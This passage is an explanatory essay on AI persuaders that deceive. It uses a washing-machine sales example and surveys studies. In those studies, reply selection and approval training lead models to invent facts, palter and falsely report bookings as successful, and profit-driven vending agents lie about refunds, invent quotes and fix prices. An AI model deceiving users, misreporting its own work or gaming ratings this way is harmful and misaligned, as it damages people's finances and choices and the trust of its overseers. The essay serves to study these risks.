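# AI persuaders that deceive: false information and choices people later regret

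## What is an automated persuader, and when does it deceive?

An automated persuader is an AI system whose goal is to change what a person believes or does. An operator can write that goal into the system's instructions, or a developer can train the system towards it by rewarding replies that change minds. The person it tries to persuade is called the persuadee. Some persuaders use facts and sound reasons. Others state falsehoods, mislead with true statements or exploit fear and guilt, which may lead the persuadee to make a choice that harms her finances, health, relationships or political interests.

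An automated persuader is meant to change people's minds, but AI systems can also persuade people by accident. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) counts both as persuasion, which it defines as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of that.

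### One sale, told three ways

Suppose an online shop sells a washing machine with an optional $90 repair plan for the years after the manufacturer's guarantee runs out. In the shop's records, 8 of every 100 machines of this model need a repair in those years, at an average cost of $300. The plan therefore saves the average buyer 0.08 × $300 = $24 in repair costs.

A chatbot handles the sale. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. Before the conversation, the shop gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer does not see. Here, the shop instructs the model to sell the plan to as many customers as possible. The chatbot appears on screen as a "product adviser" and never mentions this instruction, so it has a hidden goal, which is an aim that it pursues in the conversation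 but does not disclose.

In the honest version, the chatbot tells the customer the repair rate, the average bill and the price of the plan. It adds that the plan makes most sense for someone who could not pay $300 at short notice. The customer can do the sum herself, decide that peace of mind is worth the extra $66, and buy the plan.

Suppose the chatbot instead writes that four in ten of these machines break down, a figure that appears nowhere in the records. She buys the plan because, at that rate, it would save the average buyer $120, well above its $90 price.

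In the final case, everything the chatbot says is true. It says that a customer paid $700 for a new drum in March, that repair prices have risen five years in a row, and that the plan has paid every valid claim. It doesn't mention that 92 in 100 machines needed no repair. She concludes that breakdowns are common and ruinous, and buys the plan.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

An honest sale relies on rational persuasion, which influences people through relevant facts and sound reasons that they can examine. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from Google DeepMind, contrasts this with manipulation. It defines a manipulative output as one likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting mental biases and shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely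 to damage the person's own decision-making.

They treat deception as the special case of manipulation in which the persuadee ends up with a false belief. Plenty of manipulation involves no false belief. For example, the chatbot could make the customer feel guilty by asking what kind of parent sends children to school in dirty clothes, without misleading them about washing machines.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why the obvious candidates fail. If manipulation must bypass reason altogether, little qualifies beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as films portray them. Requiring it to be hidden would exclude guilt trips and nagging, which the target can hardly miss. A sale made using only true statements is similarly hard to classify. The sale depends on the customer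 reasoning well from what she has been told, and she does, but she lacks the one fact that would have changed her answer.

The four-in-ten figure is fabricated information, meaning a claim, source, identity or experience that a system invents and presents as real. The definition includes identities and experiences because a model can invent them as easily as a number. Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, once went offline for ten minutes. When a human player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) report the exchange in *AI Deception* and suggest that it may have helped Cicero's position by making the player trust it as a fellow human.

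The all-true sale is an example of paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates it with Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied under the traditional definition, which requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but she has deceived John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. Deception can therefore occur without a false statement, though only if someone is misled. Lying does not have this second requirement, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

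Silence is harder to classify. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* allows that a person can deceive by saying nothing, and *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites accounts on which letting someone keep a false belief is enough. If the customer already believes that these machines break down constantly, and the chatbot takes her order without mentioning repairs, it may have deceived her on those accounts. A fact-checker reading every line of the transcript would find nothing false, as with the palter.

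Coercion, as El-Sayed and colleagues use the term, relies on "irresistible incentives" such as an imminent threat of bodily injury, and it works openly. A person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion, including manipulation. The line between coercion and manipulation is not always sharp, since El-Sayed and colleagues class a chatbot's threat to end the conversation as a manipulative strategy.

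Nudging is the deliberate use of subtle, non-coercive influences to help people make better choices, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Some nudges only make information clearer. Others rely on how people react to wording. For example, patients may be more likely to accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudging argue that choosing the wording deliberately cannot be manipulative, because a surgeon has to state the odds somehow. *The Ethics of Manipulation* replies that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but this does not entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the closing doors. The reply seems right, and it applies more strongly to a shop that ticks the box for a repair plan in advance, because the shop is not trying to improve the customer's choice.

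### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the way a person is influenced, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage to the person's interests from the resulting belief or choice.

Deception and harm can occur separately. Suppose the customer buys the plan because of the invented four-in-ten figure, and the machine fails in its fourth year. The plan covers a $300 repair and leaves her $210 better off, but the chatbot still misled her. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a case of harm without deception, in which an AI system uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person slides into restrictive eating and then an eating disorder. The persuasion was legitimate but rested on incomplete knowledge of the person, as sound advice often does.

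A customer who hears the invented figure, looks up the machine's repair history and declines has lost nothing, and her judgement worked as it should. The attempt arguably wronged her, but calling it a harm is a stretch if process harm means that her reasoning was actually bypassed. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining manipulation by what an output is *likely* to do.

They argue for concentrating on process on practical grounds, because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories can help one user and harm another who is already underweight, and a developer can't tell from the text alone which of them is reading it. People also agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are bad. Both points have weight, but a developer who considered only process would overlook the eating disorder.

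The same paper sorts the damage into eight kinds: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy harm. Much later work on harmful persuasion takes this classification as its starting point. The examples are mostly hypothetical, and they show how little the kind of damage depends on the method:

- **Economic.** A mental health chatbot persuades a user to avoid public places so as to have fewer anxiety attacks. The user eventually quits work and runs into financial hardship. More predictably, a fraudster uses a model to write personalised scams, and many people lose their pensions.
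- **Personal.** Several of the eight kinds fall on a person's body, mind or relationships. A model talks a patient into following an incorrect treatment plan instead of seeing a doctor. A romantic companion persuades its user that nobody else cares for them as much, which keeps the user talking to it for longer.
- **Political.** A chatbot that is supposed to match voters with parties persuades someone to vote for a candidate who campaigned against one of that voter's core values. An autocrat adjusts a model so that it meets questions about his government with misleading statistics.

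El-Sayed and colleagues also rank methods by process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering rank highest. Human-like presentation, rapport-building and the arrangement of choices fall in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because fitting a good argument to the listener leaves the listener free to judge it. They call the ordering inexact and invite others to contest it. Personalisation's rank is the most open to challenge, since they also say it makes the worse methods more effective.

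### Earlier work on persuasive machines

Automated persuasion predates chatbots. In 1994 a program called Migraine was producing personalised information sheets for migraine patients, and by the end of the decade the study of persuasive computers had a name, captology. A set of ethical principles for designers, introduced in 1999, ruled out misinforming people to persuade them, even for their own good. A bathroom scale that understated a teenage girl's weight to protect her from an eating disorder would break this rule. Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, in *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (2016), single out the principles' golden rule, which is that designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they themselves would not agree to be persuaded of. The principles hold the people who made and bought a machine responsible for its methods, on the grounds that computers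 had shown no capacity to form intentions of their own.

*Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (Guerini, Pianesi and Stock, 2014) tested whether people would tolerate a lying machine. In the first of two studies that Stock and colleagues later summarised, 124 Italian students judged versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save a group of people at the cost of one life. Either a stationmaster or an automated surveillance system urged that person to act. The students accepted a plain argument 57% of the time and a lie 55% of the time, against 37% for an appeal to positive emotions and 24% for an appeal to negative ones. Whether the speaker was human made no detectable difference. In the second study, 81% of 237 Americans called persuasion by machines morally unacceptable in general, but that attitude did not affect their judgments of particular cases.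 The 55% acceptance of lying is surprisingly high, but it is a poor guide to commerce, where a lie might be told to sell a repair plan rather than to save lives.

### Must a machine intend to deceive?

A human seller who quotes a false breakdown rate typically knows that it is false and wants the customer to believe it. Both conditions are part of the traditional definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The intention requirement is meant to exclude accidents. In an example from *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers say that she deceived him, while many others say that she only misled him.

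It is unclear whether either condition can apply to a language model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that deception requires a system to mislead another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, and urges researchers to use the word carefully where experiments cannot establish both. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead, and that beliefs are unusually hard to attribute to language models. A model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and describing a situation to it can lead it to play a role.

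More recently, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's outputs are as consistent as they would be if they came from a single set of beliefs. Early models did poorly, but highly capable ones were coherent enough that describing them as having beliefs predicted their behaviour well. This weakens the claim that it is meaningless to say that models have beliefs, although, as the paper acknowledges, a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that they do.

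The other camp defines deception without first answering that question. Park and colleagues define it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a system deceives if its statements regularly lead people to false beliefs and this pattern is linked to something its training or task rewards. When critics object that a language model merely plays roles, Park and colleagues reply that it can then learn to play deceptive ones. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes a similar approach, borrowed from researchers on animal behaviour, who also have to describe deception without access to intentions. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) adopts Park and colleagues' definition for language models and distinguishes deception from ordinary error.

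Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, offer a more formal version. A signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The receiver's resulting action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver now believes.
3. That belief is out of line with the sender's own.

The third condition of their definition relies on an assumption about the model's mind, though they present the definition as making none. It compares the receiver's belief with the *sender's belief*, which the intention camp says nobody can establish. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only whether people come to believe false things.

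The disagreement is mainly about cases in which the shop's manager wanted only sales and nobody asked for a falsehood. If the manager instead writes a system prompt that orders the chatbot to quote a 40% breakdown rate, the manager knows the figure is false and intends to deceive, and the chatbot only passes the figure on. The traditional account already allows a person to lie to someone through an intermediary that is not a person, such as a bank's cash machine.

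Suppose instead that the invented figure was a mistake. The shop forgot to give the model its repair records, and the model made up a number because sales pitches tend to have one at that point. This is usually called hallucination. Did the chatbot deceive the customer?

On the traditional definition it did not deceive, since it neither knew nor believed that the figure was false. But philosophers who define deception by intention disagree about this requirement. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* includes another definition, from the philosopher Carson, which requires only that the speaker intentionally cause a false belief and not believe it to be true. If Michael has no view about the state of a bridge and convinces Gertrude that it is safe when it is dangerous, he has deceived her on this definition. A model instructed to sell and given no information about repairs looks much like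 Michael, if one grants it intentions.

Park and colleagues do not count a single error as deception, because it is not part of a pattern. Chen and colleagues also describe how one might tell when a pattern exists. They distinguish plain errors, errors that happen to benefit the system, and errors that the system consistently exploits. They count only the last as deception, which can be recognized by three observable signs: the false statement becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what people do.

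In the washing machine example, an experimenter could run the conversation a thousand times with an instruction to sell and a thousand times with an instruction only to inform. If the chatbot invented breakdown rates equally often under both instructions, and the rates fell on both sides of 8%, that would point to error. If the invented rates cluster well above 8%, appear mainly when the chatbot is selling, and raise purchases compared with conversations from which the experimenter has removed them, the chatbot deceives its customers by this standard, which doesn't require knowing what the chatbot believes.

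For commercial persuaders this seems the more useful test. It relies on evidence that people can collect, and it counts a system as deceptive if it sells well because its errors all favor a sale, which the traditional definition would not. The drawback is that one conversation is never enough to apply the test. A customer with a single transcript can't tell whether a false figure was an isolated error or part of a pattern, though she has paid $90 for $24 of cover either way. An isolated error can also become a pattern. If the shop later retrains the model on the conversations that ended in a sale, the ones with the four-in-ten figure will be over-represented among them.

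## Why do systems built to persuade make things up?

The chatbot that told a customer four in ten washing machines break down could have got the figure in several ways. The manager may have put it in the system prompt. The shop may have trained the chatbot to say whatever changed customers' minds, and an alarming figure changes more of them. The chatbot may have invented the figure because the shop's records contained no further argument for the repair plan. Or the shop may have rewarded it for something broader, such as sales or good ratings, and inventing a figure happened to increase them. Several of these causes can operate in one conversation, and experiments have only partly separated them.

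A system may make things up simply because someone told it to, though this may not be the usual cause, since people seem to prefer not to ask for dishonesty outright. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, of people who delegate tasks to AI. Participants cheated more when they could hand the task to an AI agent than when they had to do it themselves, especially when they could give the agent a general goal without telling it to be dishonest. A manager who would never tell a system to give customers a false figure may be quite comfortable telling it to "sell as many plans as you can".

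### How persuasion training chooses a reply

Persuasion training rewards a model for changing beliefs, either through further training or through the way its replies are selected. The most detailed evidence on it comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one political issue from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points (pp), between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group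 that had no persuasive conversation.

Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computation used in their initial training. But two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points. The versions differed in what OpenAI had done after the initial training.

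Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models for persuasion themselves. They first had open models, whose weights anyone can download, imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no detectable difference to persuasion. Reply selection did better, and it works like this at every turn:

1. The persuader model drafts at least 12 different replies to the person's last message (20 in the final experiment).
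2. A second model, called a reward model, reads the conversation so far together with each draft, and predicts how far that draft would move the person's opinion.
3. The system sends the draft with the highest prediction and throws the rest away.

A reward model scores each draft reply by predicting how much it will change the person's belief, given the conversation so far. The system sends the draft with the highest score. The model learned to make these predictions from 56,283 earlier conversations in which the researchers had recorded people's opinions before and after. The score does not include a fact-check.

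Suppose the washing machine chatbot used this method. One draft correctly says that 8 in 100 machines need a repair, and the reward model predicts that it will raise the customer's interest by 2 points. Another says 40 in 100, and its predicted gain is 9 points. The system picks the draft with the higher score, whether or not it is true, so it sends the false one. If both had scored 5, nothing in the procedure would have favoured the true one. Truth can affect the choice only indirectly, if customers tend to resist false claims and the reward model's predictions reflect that resistance.

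In open models, reply selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 pp and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 pp. It raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method does not alter the persuader model, so someone with modest equipment could use it. On models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained heavily, the average gain was only 0.63 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write such similar drafts that the reward model's choice among them makes little difference.

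Imitation, by contrast, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, which suggests that training on successful conversations doesn't always spread the falsehoods they contain. Accuracy probably rose because GPT-4o had conducted many of those conversations and was better informed than the open models that copied it. A shop that retrained a chatbot on its own sales conversations would not have this advantage.

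### More claims, and fewer of them true

The more persuasive models differed mainly in making more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Reply selection raised information density by 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models.

The instructions had a larger effect than reply selection. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. Some instructed the model to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen carefully before arguing. One instructed it to focus on facts and evidence, and another only to be as persuasive as possible. The facts prompt did best, with an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the persuasion-only prompt. The moral values and listening prompts did worse than the persuasion-only prompt. Giving the model personal information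 about the participant added less than half a point.

Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, so other differences in how the models argued could explain some of this. The correlation is also very uncertain, with a range from 0.05 to 0.99. Still, the same pattern appears across models and across training methods, and information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect that the experimental conditions produced.

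Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score 466,769 of the claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages (a correlation of 0.84), though all of these came from a single model. A claim with a low score may have been invented, but it could also be outdated, exaggerated or misremembered.

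Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the prompt that persuaded best, which told models to use information, also made the most persuasive models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this prompt, against 78% under the others. The accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. Its 16-point difference between experiments under the same kind of prompt is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one percentage, but accuracy fell in each comparison.

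The number of false claims grows faster than these percentages suggest, because the total number of claims is growing too. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training should have been the most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 pp, against 9.4 pp in the average condition, and by 26.5 pp among people who had started out disagreeing. They contained 22.1 claims each on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate:

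22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 false claims per conversation.

The average condition had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate:

5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 false claims per conversation.

A person talking to the most persuasive systems therefore heard about seven times as many false claims. The increase came more from the larger number of claims than from the higher error rate. If the error rate had stayed at 16.0%, 22.1 claims would still have included about 3.5 false ones.

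The error *rate* also rises, perhaps because the persuader runs short of true facts that support its side. A rough calculation fits this explanation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, with 62% accuracy, and fewer than 10 otherwise, with 78% accuracy. Using 25 and 10 as round figures, that is 15.5 accurate claims compared with 7.8. The 15 extra claims would then add only 7.7 accurate ones, so about half of them would be wrong. This could happen if the persuader used its best-supported facts first and then had to keep making claims. It could also happen if a request for evidence led the persuader to give precise numbers where it would otherwise have made safe general remarks. The experiments cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

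All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to systems on sale at the end of 2026. Newer models are not necessarily more accurate, however. Larger models made fewer errors among open models that had all received the same further training, but there was no such trend among the companies' own models. GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released more than two years later, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version.

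### Does the falsehood do the persuading?

If persuasion and inaccuracy rise together, the false claims might be changing people's minds, or they might accompany something else that does. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants in the second experiment talk to the largest Llama model under the usual instruction to use information, and others talk to the same model under an explicit instruction to use fabricated information. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points. Persuasion did not rise. The estimated change was −0.73 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

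This is weaker evidence than it first appears. An increase of 2.51 percentage points means about one more false claim in every 40, so the two groups heard nearly the same conversation, and the test could easily miss a real effect of falsehood. The order to lie also changed the model's behaviour very little, perhaps because earlier safety training limited the effect or because the model was already making many false claims.

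The researchers also compared all the conditions across the three experiments and found that those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. They cautiously conclude that inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it.

If persuasion depends on the number of claims and not on their accuracy, a false claim helps the persuader as much as a true one. A system that has run out of true claims can then become more persuasive by making up others, and selecting replies for persuasiveness will favor the replies that contain them. How far this holds depends on whether people notice false claims, which other experiments have tested more directly.

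### Training for approval

Few companies try to train a political persuader, but nearly all want satisfied users. To satisfy users, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people rate highly. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how this training affected a shopping assistant.

In their simulated shop, a user asks for a product with some feature, such as 5G on a phone. The user sees only the prices, while the assistant sees a table of features. In each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers edited the table to list the cheapest item as having the feature, list it as lacking the feature, or leave that entry blank. Recommending the cheapest item is tempting because a user who gets the feature at the lowest price will be happiest. The researchers then compared Llama 3 8B before and after training for immediate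 user satisfaction.

When the entry was blank, the original model usually answered that it did not know, but it wrongly claimed the feature was present 20.9% of the time and absent 16.8% of the time. After training, those rates were 84.5% and 5.8%. When the table listed the feature as absent, false claims that it was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

Where entries were blank, the original model made errors both for and against the sale, as expected from guessing without information. Training it for satisfaction made nearly all of these errors favour the sale. By the standard Chen and colleagues proposed for telling deception from error, the original model was mostly making mistakes and the trained one was deceiving its customers.

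The training might simply have confused the model about which products had which features. Liang and colleagues looked for this by putting the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and reading off the probability it gave each answer, which they treat as its belief. They then calculated a "bullshit index", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of the word for speech that is indifferent to truth:

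index = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement and whether it asserts that statement to the user. An index near 0 means that its claims depend closely on its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they have little to do with them. (A perfectly consistent liar would also score 0, since one could work out the truth by reversing everything it said.) Training raised the index by 0.285. The model could still often pick the right answer in the quiz, but that answer had less influence on what it told customers. Whether a probability in a quiz amounts to a belief is open to dispute, though the gap between the two sets of answers is there either way.

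Paltering, or misleading with true statements, was among the faults that grew most after training, and it became the most damaging. Before training, an instance of paltering reduced the quality of the user's purchase about as much as an unsupported claim did. After training, the harm from each instance of paltering nearly doubled, while the harm from each unsupported claim barely changed.

A prompt alone can lead models to make more unsupported claims, without further training. Liang and colleagues also gave several companies' models a prompt in which the assistant had to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. Unsupported claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most commercial chatbots are in a similar position, since they work for a company while appearing to help its customers.

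User ratings can also reward a system for lying about its own work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model reported the error. Over repeated rounds of training, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

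The researchers tried to prevent this by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of booking. It could do this without saying anything false, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another task, users talked to the model about personal problems, and only some of them would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else sound advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training.

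No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected misconduct to earn good ratings. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often real users reward a lie. They do show that ordinary training will teach a model to lie where lying earns good ratings, even if the model had received safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well.

### Competing for buyers and voters

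*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competing with other sellers makes models less truthful. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. An audience of 20 simulated people compared two messages at a time and picked one. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

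The models worked under a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade only with accurate claims. The sales prompt, for instance, told them to stay true to the product description. Another model then checked the speeches and posts for numbers that did not appear in the source, a narrow kind of fabrication that is easy to detect. It checked the sales pitches more broadly, for deceptive or unfair practices. The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault.

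| Fault | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitch | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Deceptive sales pitch | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Invented numbers in a speech | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Invented numbers in a speech | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Invented numbers in a post | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
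| Invented numbers in a post | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most of the rates rose from low starting levels, though Llama's posts became more accurate. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou report in their summary is a change from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches. The 6.3% increase in sales they report alongside it comes from the other version of the training. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive while its sales hardly improved, so the extra falsehoods do not seem to have won it many customers.

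Some of the faults were small. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, but the article said at least 78.

The simulated audience also affected the results. Its characters had short biographies, and the two examples El and Zou print are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. When the researchers replaced these characters with profiles listing only facts such as age, education and income, deceptive pitches still increased by 18% on average, but invented numbers in speeches no longer rose on average. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou point out that real customers may know things a simulated audience does not, and may punish a seller they catch making things up.

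A model made false claims about two-thirds of the time in one study and in under 3% of its pitches in the other. The instruction to stay faithful and the amount of true material available probably each explain part of the difference. A model writing a pitch from a full product description has plenty of true things to say. The shopping assistant was asked directly about a feature the product did not have, and no true answer would have pleased the customer.

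### Agents with a profit target

By 2026, researchers were giving models whole businesses to run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, built by the company Andon Labs, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. It is judged only on profit, and persuading people is one way to make a profit.

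Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to put 20 commercial models in charge of such a machine. Each model began with $500 and an instruction to maximise profit. The researchers neither told the models to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade it. Some models refused refunds by telling customers that a defect was normal product variation, and some cited company policies that did not exist. Others agreed with competitors to fix prices.

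The cost of running the models contributed to this. The simulation charged them for the text they generated, including their reasoning, so considering a refund request carefully cost money even if they refused it. According to their reasoning logs, models that had at first weighed each request later dismissed most of them, often without reading them properly.

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately to raise profits. The logs support a link between the misconduct and that goal, but they are less reliable as evidence of deliberate intent. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models wrote reasoning that justified whatever behaviour had earned good ratings, often by appealing to the user's good. They warn that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

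Andon Labs has found similar conduct in several Anthropic models. Inc. reports that, according to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described Claude Fable 5 falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes, and that it paid only $8.54 in refunds over six simulated years of competition with other models.

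The standard instructions for this test tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. A model could reasonably take that as permission to lie, though it is not an order to. The suppliers and customers are also simulated, and an invented price quote is a familiar bluff among human buyers. A false reason for refusing a refund is harder to excuse, because the customer has already paid and has not agreed to bargain.

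A profit target does not always lead a model to lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, reports no instance of the deception seen in earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same target as the others, so the difference must come from the model itself, presumably from its training. It also earned much less than its predecessors. Honesty does not explain why it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and charged too much when it had competitors. Honesty may explain some of its weak bargaining, since Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and a buyer who will not invent a rival's lower quote has one less way to bring a price down.

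## Does false information persuade as well as true information?

In a short conversation, false information usually persuades people about as well as true information, because people rarely notice that it is false. Truth has a clear advantage mainly when the persuader must stay accurate but has little true evidence for the conclusion it is arguing for.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

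Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part, so their belief could rise or fall. Each participant then talked to a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. Participants sent four or five messages on average.

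The first of the four studies used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One participant started at 49 on the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model cited supposedly classified documents and said laboratories had found barium and strontium in air samples, and the participant finished at 99.

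The second study used the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to customers. Belief in conspiracy theories rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for them and fell by about 13 when it argued against them, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop the model from promoting them.

In the first study, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, a difference the averages don't show. Of these people, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it, among whom small shifts were more common. The model often convinced people that a theory might have some truth to it, but it was better at getting them to abandon one altogether.

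These results only approximately compare true and false information, because participants chose the theories themselves. Some chose the theory that the Moon landing was faked, which is false, but others chose a laboratory origin for COVID-19, which is unresolved and which a model can argue for without misleading anyone.

### Questions with a right answer

Quiz questions make it clearer which side is true. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Most quiz takers chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who was paid for succeeding. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to push the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that the persuader might be a person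 or an AI, and that its advice might not be helpful.

They chose the answer Claude was pushing 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This makes truth look about twice as persuasive, but many people would have chosen the right answer without any help. Suppose that people working alone get *a*% of the questions right. The two effects are then:

- truthful persuasion: 88.6 − *a*
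- deceptive persuasion: 45.7 − (100 − *a*) = *a* − 54.3

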